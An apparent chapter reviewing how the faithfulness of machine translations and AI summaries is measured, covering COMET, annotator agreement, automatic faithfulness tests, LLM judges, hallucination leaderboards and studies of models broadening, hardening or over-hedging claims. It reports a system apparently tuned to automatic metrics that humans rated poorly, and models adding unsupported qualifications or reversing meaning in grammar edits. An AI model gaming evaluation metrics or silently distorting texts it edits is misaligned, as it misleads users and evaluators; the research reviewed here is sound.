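Marking errors by hand is expensive, so researchers train neural networks to predict the results. The best known is COMET. A related model, COMET-KIWI, produced the faithfulness scores in Griebel and Underwood's study of novels. Earlier metrics such as BLEU measured similarity to a reference translation, much as Miller and Beebe-Center did with shared words. COMET is instead trained on human judgements. *CHORUS* (2026), which presents a tool for professional translators, lists three kinds of these judgements: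 overall ratings, measures of how much editing a translation needed, and MQM annotations. Because COMET's score predicts what human raters would have decided, it reflects their notion of fidelity, including what they overlook.

Automatic scoring can also go wrong in ways that human raters do not. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) first ranked all the entries automatically, mostly with learned metrics and LLM judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for all but one language pair, but human annotators generally preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had used the same kind of metrics as a training signal. The gap was widest for English into Egyptian Arabic, where the system ranked first automatically but got 3.2 out of 100 from the annotators. Systems often wrote Modern Standard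 Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that metrics without information about the target language are likely to miss.

Kocmi and colleagues also tested how COMET-KIWI scores translations with missing text. Complete human translations averaged 0.55, their first halves 0.38 and their first quarters 0.32. The metric penalizes omissions, but cutting three quarters of a translation lowered the average score by only about 42%.

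### How far do annotators agree?

In 2025, WMT used Error Span Annotation, a simpler method than MQM, for 14 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation. Annotators highlight each error, mark it as minor or major without classifying it further, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. WMT used full MQM annotation for the other two pairs.

Agreement between annotators, measured as the correlation between their scores on a shared set of passages, ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. These extremes probably reflect the translations more than the annotators. Average scores in Egyptian Arabic ranged from 0.9 to 78.5, and annotators can easily agree that a system writing the wrong variety of the language should score low. In Maasai every system averaged below 10, so there were few differences in quality to agree on. The low correlations for Chinese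 (0.23) and Japanese (0.28) are more worrying because these translations, with averages between about 68 and 89, were of the kind people use.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement in points, which is easier to interpret. When two professional translators scored the same English-to-Japanese translation, their scores differed by an average of 13 to 20 points out of 100, depending on the set-up. In the new guidelines, "good" covers 65 to 80 and "acceptable" covers 45 to 60, so a difference of that size can move a translation from one category to the next. Showing annotators three translations of the same document side by side reduced the average difference from 20 points to 17 and the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54. Seeing an error in one translation apparently helps annotators notice errors in the others.

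The guidelines also cover omissions and additions, the two problems that Carroll's scale could not handle. Annotators apply a special tag when a translation omits "important source text", and they must count unsupported extra text as a major error. They still have to judge what is "important", though a brief could settle much of that. For its latest competition, WMT (2026) planned to evaluate translations side by side and to attach instructions to each text, counting failure to follow them as an error.

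*Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024) compared annotators' scores for 100 passages translated into Korean and found that they agreed less about style (a correlation of 0.34) than about fluency (0.57) or accuracy (0.54).

Competitions can tolerate this much noise because they average over many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needed about 950 ratings per system for English into German and 3,700 for Chinese into English. Someone auditing a single summary has nothing to average, so the highlighted errors are more useful than the score. A second reader can do little to check a score of 81.5, but can compare "must have" with "probably need" and decide whether the first annotator was right.

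## What do automatic tests of summary faithfulness measure?

Nobody can mark errors by hand in every summary that language models now write. Researchers have been building automatic tests since the early 2000s.

### Shared words and embeddings

For years the standard test was ROUGE (2004), which counts how many of the words and short phrases in a reference summary, written by a person for the same document, also occur in the summary being tested. Miller and Beebe-Center scored translations in much the same way. ROUGE doesn't use the source document. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) points out that a summary can therefore score well by covering the same topics as the reference while adding details that the source doesn't contain. The paper cites research from 2020 in which over 30% of machine-written summaries had unsupported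 content and ROUGE scores did not correlate with faithfulness.

BERTScore, from about the same time as that research, makes allowance for synonyms by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word or a whole text, so that expressions with related meanings get similar lists. To compare two embeddings, u and v, a program usually calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

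cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

A result of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore matches each word of the summary with the most similar word in the reference, so it still ignores the source. A program can also embed the whole source and the whole summary and compare the two embeddings, which removes the need for a reference.

### Checking statements against the source

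Most later tests check whether the source supports the summary, without using a reference. The simplest use a natural language inference model, trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. Given the source and one sentence of the summary, the model estimates the probabilities that the source entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. FactCC (2020) sorts sentences into supported and unsupported in this way. SummaC (2022) compares each summary sentence with individual sentences of the source and combines the results. Williams averaged such probabilities for the clinical trial summaries and also reported the share of each summary's sentences with a probability above 0.5.

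Question-answering tests such as QAGS (2020) take three steps:

1. One model writes questions that the summary answers.
2. Another model answers each question twice, first from the summary alone and then from the source alone.
3. The program scores how well the two sets of answers match.

For rendering C of the refund policy, the first step could produce the question "Why do larger refunds need a manager's sign-off?" The answer in the summary is "to prevent fraud", but there is no answer in the source. This catches the addition that Miller and Beebe-Center's questions would miss, but questions that come only from the summary miss omissions. For example, nothing in rendering B would prompt a question about different cards.

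A sentence can be partly right, so other tests split it into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. FActScore (2023) introduced this for biographies, using a language model to split the sentences. C's second sentence becomes "Larger refunds probably need a manager's sign-off" and "The sign-off is meant to prevent fraud". The program then looks for support for each claim and finds it only for the first.

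Finally, an LLM judge can do any of this from written instructions. It may grade a whole summary at once, or one sentence or claim at a time. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition whose organizers combined the methods. Their software split each medical note into atomic claims, and a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, checked the claims against the transcript. The organizers reported faithfulness and coverage as separate scores.

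### Two scores for the refund policy

Counting whole sentences, the two calculations for the refund renderings are:

faithfulness = summary sentences that the source supports ÷ all summary sentences

coverage = source sentences that the summary recovers ÷ all source sentences

| Rendering | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A ("must have") | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| B (first sentence only) | 1/1 | 1/4 |
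| C ("to prevent fraud") | 3/4 | 4/4 |

A gets full coverage only if "must have" is taken to imply "probably need". That is defensible, since whatever is certain is also probable. But "probably" normally signals that the writer wasn't sure, and a checker who counts that uncertainty as content would give A 3/4.

B gets a perfect score for faithfulness even though it omits the ban on using a different card. Its coverage score shows that a lot is missing but not what. A rendering that dropped only the ban would score 3/4 for coverage, as would one that dropped only the expiry date, but losing the ban would probably matter much more to a shop.

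A and C tie on both measures, although only A is likely to change what a clerk does. Splitting the sentences into claims separates them only slightly, because C then has four supported claims out of five and A still has three out of four. These fractions don't show how serious the errors are, so an auditor also needs the list of failed statements.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* uses the same formula for faithfulness but measures coverage against a list of key facts instead of every source sentence. GPT-4o extracts the facts by category. For a meeting, the categories are opinions, decisions, proposals, reports and factual information. Three models then check each fact. Two specialists preferred these lists to generic ones in 75% of comparisons. The paper acknowledges that the categories still can't show what a particular reader needs,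 since one reader of a medical paper may want the treatments and another the epidemiology.

On this benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English summaries averaged 89.4% for faithfulness but only 52.7% for coverage of key facts, so summaries can score well on faithfulness while omitting many key facts. These omissions aren't necessarily failures, because the request was just to summarize the text and didn't specify a length or purpose.

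The guidelines for the model that advised this benchmark's human annotators allow omissions and also "using broader terms instead of detail and specific information". Under that rule, "There is a restriction on which card staff may use" would be a faithful summary of the ban, although a clerk couldn't follow it. The check for key facts requires the complete information, so it should catch the loss. A lenient rule for faithfulness is reasonable only if somebody also reports coverage.

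### Can one similarity score replace both?

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested whether embeddings could provide a single measure of closeness, which would be more convenient than two fractions. For each of 83,263 short texts, a language model wrote two variants. The first kept every fact but changed the style and was usually much longer. The second copied the text almost exactly but changed one detail, such as "a magnesium surface" to "a beryllium surface".

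In 99.58% of the 8,327 test cases, an ordinary embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite. This was a hard test, because the rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals. Still, rendering A is the same kind of altered copy, so such a model would probably rate it closer to the refund policy than it would rate a careful paraphrase in new words.

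Adeola then trained the model to score the faithful rewrites above the altered copies. It did so in 29.37% of cases, a large improvement, but the altered copy still scored higher most of the time. Adeola also tested the model on 1,600 summaries of news articles that experts had rated for consistency with their sources. Training reduced the correlation between the model's similarity scores and the experts' ratings from 0.2061 to 0.0198, or practically nothing.

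Adeola explains the fall by the difference between two relations. If F(T) is the set of facts that a text T expresses, then:

same facts: F(summary) = F(source)

faithful summary: F(summary) ⊆ F(source)

The first requires the two sets to be identical, while the second requires only that everything in the summary also be in the source. Training for the first teaches the model to penalize omissions, and every summary omits something. The model's accuracy at recognizing entailment between sentences also fell from 71% to 53%, which supports this explanation. It may not fully explain the results, because the correlations with experts' ratings of coherence and fluency collapsed too. The training pushed most similarity scores towards the top of the scale and may have blurred other distinctions.

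Even if the training had worked perfectly, cosine similarity, like any symmetric score, would give the same number whichever text was the source. It therefore can't distinguish the actual case, in which B is a faithful extract of the policy, from the reverse, in which B is the source and the policy contains three invented rules.

### Harmless edits and long documents

A test that does account for direction may still give a different score when only the wording changes. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied six tests to summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. They had GPT-4o edit the summaries in seven ways that should not make them less faithful, including paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening and replacing statements with logically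 equivalent negations. In the refund policy, the last kind of edit might turn "These rules end on 31 March" into "These rules do not apply after 31 March".

Scores on all six tests changed, though by different amounts. AlignScore, a model trained on entailment, question answering and summarization, gave court summaries much lower scores after paraphrasing. UniEval consistently gave the negations lower scores. MiniCheck, a classifier that checks one sentence at a time, was the steadiest, but it also handled negations poorly, especially in the legal texts.

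Long documents are also difficult to score because many of these tests can process only a short passage. Mujahid and colleagues used a common workaround. For each summary sentence, their program finds the most similar sentences in the source and scores the summary sentence against each of them, along with the source sentences around it. It keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, then averages these scores over the summary. When they included two neighbouring sentences on each side instead of none, AlignScore's average for the same court summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64. A score of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the program searched for evidence.

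General statements, which are common in good summaries, also tended to get lower scores in the legal and fiction collections, probably because their support is spread over many parts of the source.

Mujahid and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgements. They relied on an automatic entailment check to confirm that GPT-4o's edits had kept the meaning, so some of the drops in score may have been correct. This uncertainty doesn't affect the result about neighbouring sentences.

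### What the human labels reward

Developers usually validate a faithfulness test by checking how well it agrees with human judgments. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found a problem with those judgments. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. But most benchmarks record only one human verdict per summary, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators pass a summary when most of it is right.

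Five language models labeled every sentence in four collections as supported (1) or unsupported (0). Each summary's labels were then combined by taking either their minimum or their mean. The minimum follows the strict definition, because one unsupported sentence makes the score 0, while the mean gives partial credit. Renderings A and C would both get a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if annotators apply the strict rule and the models make few enough errors, the human verdicts must correlate more closely with the minimum than with the mean. They labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand and found the models' error rates low enough. In two collections, however, the human verdicts correlated more closely with the mean for all five models. On HaluEval, by far the largest collection, the correlations for the most accurate model were 0.47 with the mean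 and 0.39 with the minimum. In the other two collections, the correlation with the mean was higher for only three of the five models.

They also reviewed summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had rejected at least one sentence. They confirmed that 61 of 78 such sentences were unsupported. Some of these errors were scraps of website text that had got into the summary, not false statements. In one of the two collections with uniform results, more than half of the sampled sentences were fragments too unclear to label. The evidence from HaluEval is therefore stronger than that from the rest.

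The same leniency appeared within sentences. In a collection of dialogue summaries, 13.9% of the sentences that experts had labelled faithful contained at least one claim that all five models rejected. The sign-off sentence in C similarly attaches an invented reason to a supported claim. A test that agrees closely with such labels may also fail to detect the invented reason.

Showing annotators a model's verdict can make their labels less accurate. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* re-examined an earlier benchmark whose annotators had seen one model's verdict on each sentence. About 95% of their mistakes matched that verdict. Annotators for the paper's new benchmark saw arguments for and against each sentence as well as a tentative verdict, and their accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 80.1% for the earlier benchmark.

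### Additions that happen to be true

So far every unsupported statement has counted as an error, but translators routinely add things. In their 1958 comparison of French and English style, Jean-Paul Vinay and Jean Darbelnet described a technique they called explicitation, in which the translator states what the source leaves implicit because the context or situation makes it clear. The linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka suggested in 1986 that translations tend to be more explicit than their sources, whatever the two languages. If she was right, some additions come from translating itself and not from carelessness.

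A paraphrase of the refund policy can add information to different degrees. Replacing "larger refunds" with "refunds over $200" only repeats a figure from the policy's previous sentence. Replacing "$200" with "200 US dollars" relies on knowing where the shop is. Adding "to prevent fraud" goes further, because neither the policy nor general knowledge can confirm it. A strict entailment test should accept the first change and reject the other two, without distinguishing between them.

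FaithBench (2025), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (the field's word for content that the source contradicts or doesn't support), has a separate label for harmless additions. It contains 750 summaries, because ten language models each summarized the same 75 articles. Annotators marked hallucinated passages and sorted them into three groups:

- Unwanted passages contradict the article, or add something that neither the article nor general knowledge supports.
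- Benign passages are absent from the article, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports them, so a reader would accept or even welcome them.
- Questionable passages are those on which people could reasonably disagree.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gave each summary the most serious label that a majority of its annotators chose. They labelled 396 summaries unwanted, 84 benign and 67 questionable, and 203 had no hallucination. These proportions don't show how often models hallucinate in general, because the articles in FaithBench were chosen for disagreement among automatic detectors.

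The benign label is useful, but it is broader than explicitation. Explicitation, as Vinay and Darbelnet describe it, relies on what the source already implies, whereas a benign addition may be true without being implied by the source. Suppose an article mentions a country's prime minister without naming her, and a summary supplies the right name. Most readers would be grateful for the name, but it would mislead a lawyer who wants to know whether the article identified her. An auditor could record separately whether a statement has support in the source and whether it is true, then use the brief to decide which true additions are welcome.

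Automatic judges are not yet good at making this distinction. Tamber and colleagues tested one that could label a summary "consistent", "benign" or "unwanted". It labeled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly, and labeled 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted.

### How reliable are judges and leaderboards now?

That judge was the best in their study. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so guessing scores about 50%. Across four collections, the best ordinary detector was GPT-4o reading whole summaries, which averaged 77.4%. It averaged 73.0% when it checked lists of claims instead, so splitting a summary into smaller pieces doesn't guarantee a better verdict. On FaithBench, no ordinary detector exceeded 68.8%.

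FaithJudge shows a language model judge nine other summaries of the same article, with their human annotations, before it grades the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench reached 84.0%. That figure excludes summaries labelled benign or questionable, and the judge still passed 74 of the 396 with unwanted content. Because people must already have annotated several summaries of the document, FaithJudge is practical for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but not for checking a summary of a new contract.

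More recent results are little more reassuring. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared seven detectors on six tasks, including summarization and translation. It scored them by F1, which is high only when a detector finds most of the unsupported sentences and raises few false alarms. GPT-5-mini, with reasoning switched on, had the best overall sentence-level score, 0.691, but scored only 0.493 on FaithBench. A detector trained on the RAGTruth collection scored 0.845 on that collection's summaries but 0.349 on FaithBench. A high score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance on another. GPT-5-mini is a small model, so larger ones may well do better.

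Some of the apparent failures may be the annotators' mistakes. Of the 10,066 passages that people had marked as hallucinated, GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 completely. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of those misses as errors in the human labels. If that is right, the annotators flagged sound passages, which is the opposite of the error in Zhang and colleagues' study, where people passed unsupported sentences. But no person checked GPT-5.4's classification, so it doesn't establish whether the annotators or GPT-5-mini were right.

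Another way to test judges is to see whether they agree with one another. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that three judges ranked summarizing models in much the same order. It also compared seven models with human annotations of 120 summaries, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed closely with the annotations. Consistent rankings make a leaderboard reproducible, but judges that miss the same errors will also agree. In the competition on medical notes, the automatic score that decided the ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the judge's faithfulness grades across 21 entries. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* cautions that both measures ultimately come from language models, and that they may agree less on individual notes.

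Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs the best-known leaderboard. The company has each model summarize the same set of unpublished articles, then scores each summary from 0 to 1 with its own detector. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), which copies figures from the leaderboard's May 2026 edition, lists rates of 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

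Gaps of this size are hard to interpret. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, the free version of Vectara's detector had an average balanced accuracy of 65.8% on whole summaries. The leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may be better, but a two-point difference could still come from how each model's style affects the detector. These rates also can't be compared with that of the best entry in the medical competition, where the judge found hallucinations in 0.08% of claims, because the leaderboard counts summaries rather than claims. If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with 20 claims has almost a 10% chance of containing at least one error.

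The hallucination rate also doesn't measure coverage, so a model could score extremely well by returning only the first sentence of every article.

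## How do AI summaries and rewrites change meaning in practice?

Leaderboards count faulty summaries but don't show whether the faults have anything in common. An auditor has to look for unrelated mistakes one at a time, but if most of a model's mistakes go in the same direction, she knows where to look. Someone who reads hundreds of summaries with the same slant will also end up with a skewed view, even though each change is small.

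### Errors and shifts

Translation scholars have long studied recurring changes. In *Translation Shifts*, Catford (1965) defined a shift as a departure from formal correspondence, roughly the match between items that do the same job in two languages. In Munday's example, the Spanish counterpart of "belongings" is "efectos personales", so a translator who writes "mi bolso" ("my bag") for "my belongings" has made a shift. A shift need not be a mistake. "A medical student" becomes "un étudiant en médecine" because French uses a noun where English uses the adjective "medical". Catford also reported how often some shifts occur. In one set of French texts with English translations, the French definite article became "the" 64.6% of the time, so he gave that match a probability of 0.65.

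In 1995 the Israeli scholar Gideon Toury proposed that such changes also follow a pattern, which he called the law of growing standardization. Translators tend to replace a text's unusual features with options more habitual in the culture they are writing for. In *On Toury's laws of how translators translate*, Pym reports that translators drop the Australian expressions he puts into academic papers, such as "rarer than a blue-arsed fly", or substitute something ordinary. Toury's second law, interference, concerns features of the source that carry over into the translation. Pym attributes both tendencies to caution, since translators are seldom rewarded for taking risks.

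We can tell standardization from scattered error in a model's output by counting the changes in each direction. The comparison has to account for how far each claim could shift in either direction, because a very broad claim can hardly become broader.

### Do summaries make findings broader?

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Two coders classified a text's conclusions as "generalized" if they included at least one of the following:

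- a generic, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers ("parental warmth is protective")
- a finding in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to do something

They classified all other conclusions as "restricted". A third coder, who didn't know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them and agreed closely.

One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo.

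Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain generalized conclusions. The newer models' results on 100 medical abstracts are the most useful for checking whether summaries broaden or narrow conclusions. Eighty of these abstracts had only restricted conclusions, which a summary could broaden, and the other 20 had generalized conclusions, which a summary could narrow. The percentages below are shares of each group.

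| Model | Broadened, simple request | Narrowed, simple request | Broadened, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) | 73 (91%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) | 8 (10%) |

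A model that changed wording at random would broaden the meaning about as often as it narrowed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes close to this balance, so its changes look like scattered errors. LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o clearly favor one direction. The models in between are harder to judge because a single summary changes the "narrowed" figure by five percentage points.

The last column shows the results when the models were told not to introduce any inaccuracies. Three of the four models tested broadened more abstracts than without this instruction, and DeepSeek broadened more than twice as many. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test this.

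They also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with ones experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The difference is smaller in percentages. If half of the experts' summaries had generalized conclusions, for example, 83% of the models' would. The models might have compared better with university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate.

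### How readers take a broad claim

Whether the broader wording does harm depends on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely it applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people). ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered the same questions 50 times.

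Wording changed readers' ratings by only about a third of a point. They rated past-tense claims 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged claims 0.30 lower. Ratings of generics differed about as much between groups of readers. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 higher and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. A scientist who writes a generic may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands.

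Peters and colleagues think the models' high ratings may help explain why their summaries contain so many generics. This is possible, but rating a claim differs from summarizing a paper. The results also cast doubt on an earlier proposal by Peters and Chin-Yee that developers make models summarize findings in the past tense, because laypeople also read past-tense claims more broadly than experts did. Among people who expressed a preference, 64% thought "this study suggests" was the best way to report a moderately strong finding and only 6% chose the generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time.

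Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that much of what Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overgeneralization may not be error. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write. The discussion sections of the same papers routinely go further, and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely summaries matched the abstract's wording and could not separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

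This is a good reason not to count every broadening as a fault. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be warranted and can make science easier to follow, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported each claim. But they asked the model only for a summary, which gave it no reason to interpret. Readers can also draw their own inferences from a narrow claim, but they can't recover "26 weeks" from "effective and safe". Asking the model what a study means for patients would justify more generalizing, ideally with the study's limits included.

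### Certainty in newer models

Grawitch tried the study's three requests on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same broadening, though he notes that one article proves little. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of recent models, examined certainty instead of scope. Models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and rewrote them as news, and an LLM judge decided which version of each sentence sounded more certain. In a check against 129 people, the judge matched the average opinion better than a typical participant did, although the participants often disagreed with one another.

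The five main models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the sentences they paraphrased. For news, the range was 44.3% to 75.3%. Most of the models raised certainty (as rendering A of the refund policy does) more often than they lowered it. Four of the five raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones, so the original sentences' starting certainty doesn't explain the difference.

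The direction was not the same for every model, however. These are the results for the largest version tested from each of three companies when it rewrote findings as news:

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

Belem and colleagues also tried adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty. With all three, the share of changed sentences fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrase. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal, so naming the property to keep seems to work better than asking for accuracy in general.

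They also found that making the output less random increased the changes, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found that the least random setting reduced broad conclusions. The two results need not conflict, because a claim's scope and certainty can change independently. For example, "The drug may help patients" is both broad and hedged. An auditor should therefore check both scope and certainty.

### Omissions in medicine and news

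The same models changed certainty less often in radiology reports. They changed it in 12.5% to 38.3% of single sentences, but in only 2% to 5% when they reworked the findings of whole reports. For whole reports, though, the judge first had to match each original sentence to its counterpart in the new version. Dropped sentences have no counterpart to compare, so omissions don't affect the result.

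The coding of scope has a similar gap. The dulaglutide summary's conclusion left out the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index, which a patient hoping to lose weight would want to know, but the coders recorded only that the claim had become broader. Peters and Chin-Yee present their results as a challenge to a 2024 study by Van Veen and colleagues, in which the best models' clinical summaries were preferred to those of human experts for completeness and correctness. Both studies could be right, since a summary can include every important finding and still state some of them too broadly. Evaluations of clinical summaries therefore need a separate score for coverage, as in the competition on doctor-patient conversations.

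Peters and Chin-Yee cite BBC research from 2025 that found misrepresentations in 15% of ChatGPT's news summaries, 17% of Perplexity's, 27% of Copilot's and 34% of Gemini's. These figures suggest that the problem is common outside science, but they don't separate omissions from distortions or show the direction of the distortions.

*Lost in Translation*, an abstract about AI summaries of Urdu newspaper archives, lists four kinds of distortion. In the most serious, the summary reverses the article's judgement of its subject. The list is useful for checking summaries, but the abstract doesn't yet show how often these distortions occur. It refers to higher rates in newspapers from before 1990, but gives no figures and describes the analysis of its 120 articles as still to come.

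### When models become too cautious

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes GPT-5.4's tendency to lower certainty less surprising. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. They then counted qualifications that had no support in the paragraph, such as saying that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion.

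In paragraphs analysing results, the authors had written 0.04 of these qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 1.30 for GPT-6-astra. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims across all the paragraphs, while no other model retracted more than 1%. None of the models added qualifications when asked only to polish the text, but GPT-6-astra added nearly as many when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph as when asked to prepare one for peer review. Asking for accuracy made this newer model's revisions more guarded, whereas it had made older models' summaries broader.

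Two doctoral students compared some of GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers. Of the 48 claims that both agreed it had changed, both considered 28 changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They also reviewed 60 qualifications added by three models, and both called 36 of them redundant. A warranted retraction may be excellent advice, but it attributes to the authors a doubt they never expressed, so it would be more useful as a comment in the margin.

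LLM judges may encourage models to add unsupported qualifications. Two models acting as reviewers gave revisions lower scores after another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications. By contrast, four human readers found GPT-6-astra's guarded versions harder to read than its polished ones.

Toury's law may explain why the shifts go in opposite directions. A model may move a text toward the habits of the kind of writing the request mentions, which would make it more confident for news and more guarded for peer review. The evidence for this is mixed. Human journalists had changed the certainty of only 23.9% of the findings in Belem and colleagues' collection, far fewer than the models, so imitation of real news can't fully explain the models' changes. The explanation also fits a shift in either direction, so it is too easy to confirm unless someone states the expected habit before looking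 at the output.

Published writing seems to have become more standardized. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words in machine learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. The phrase "existing methods often" appeared 10.3 times as often, while the number of abstracts grew only 1.68-fold. These changes are consistent with AI editing, though researchers may also have changed how they write for other reasons.

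### Edits that should have been small

A request to correct grammar gives a model the least reason to change meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests after first studying how people write with a model's help. In that first study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the 27 people who relied on it heavily than among the 45 who had no model. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

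The trial randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let the model write for them, so the trial doesn't establish that the model made anyone's essay neutral.

The second study avoids this difficulty because the models revised essays that people had already written. In 2021, 86 university students had written about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They used five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, and expand it.

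One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which counts against the student's conclusion, yet it also made that conclusion firmer by dropping "perhaps".

The expert's comments make such cases harder to interpret. They covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with the instruction to correct only grammar. But the comments can't explain all the changes, since the models changed emotional language even more without them. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

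To measure changes in meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues embedded each draft and plotted the results in two dimensions. The students' revisions shifted their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted them much further, nearly all the same way, into an area that no student's essay occupied. All three models did this, though to a lesser extent when told to make minimal edits or correct only grammar.

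The common direction is strong evidence of a systematic shift, but the shift may not be in meaning, because embeddings also change with style and length, as Adeola's test showed. Replacing "I" with abstract nouns in every essay could move them all the same way without changing anyone's opinion. The largest movements came from completing and expanding the essays, which add material. An embedding could also fail to capture the reversal in the grammar edit, because swapping "perks" and "cons" leaves the sentence on the same topic.

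The edited essays that Abdulhai and colleagues quote show changed conclusions, but we can't estimate from selected examples how common such changes are. To measure this, readers who don't know who made each revision could record each essay's position before and after editing, then count how many essays switched sides and in which direction.

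## Can translating a text back show what was lost?

Having people read every text before and after a rewrite is slow, and if the rewrite is a translation, they must also know both languages. In a common shortcut called the round trip, one person translates the text, another translates the result back, and someone who knows only the first language compares the back-translation with the original. The same procedure can check an edit if someone can undo the edit.

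### Back-translation in survey research

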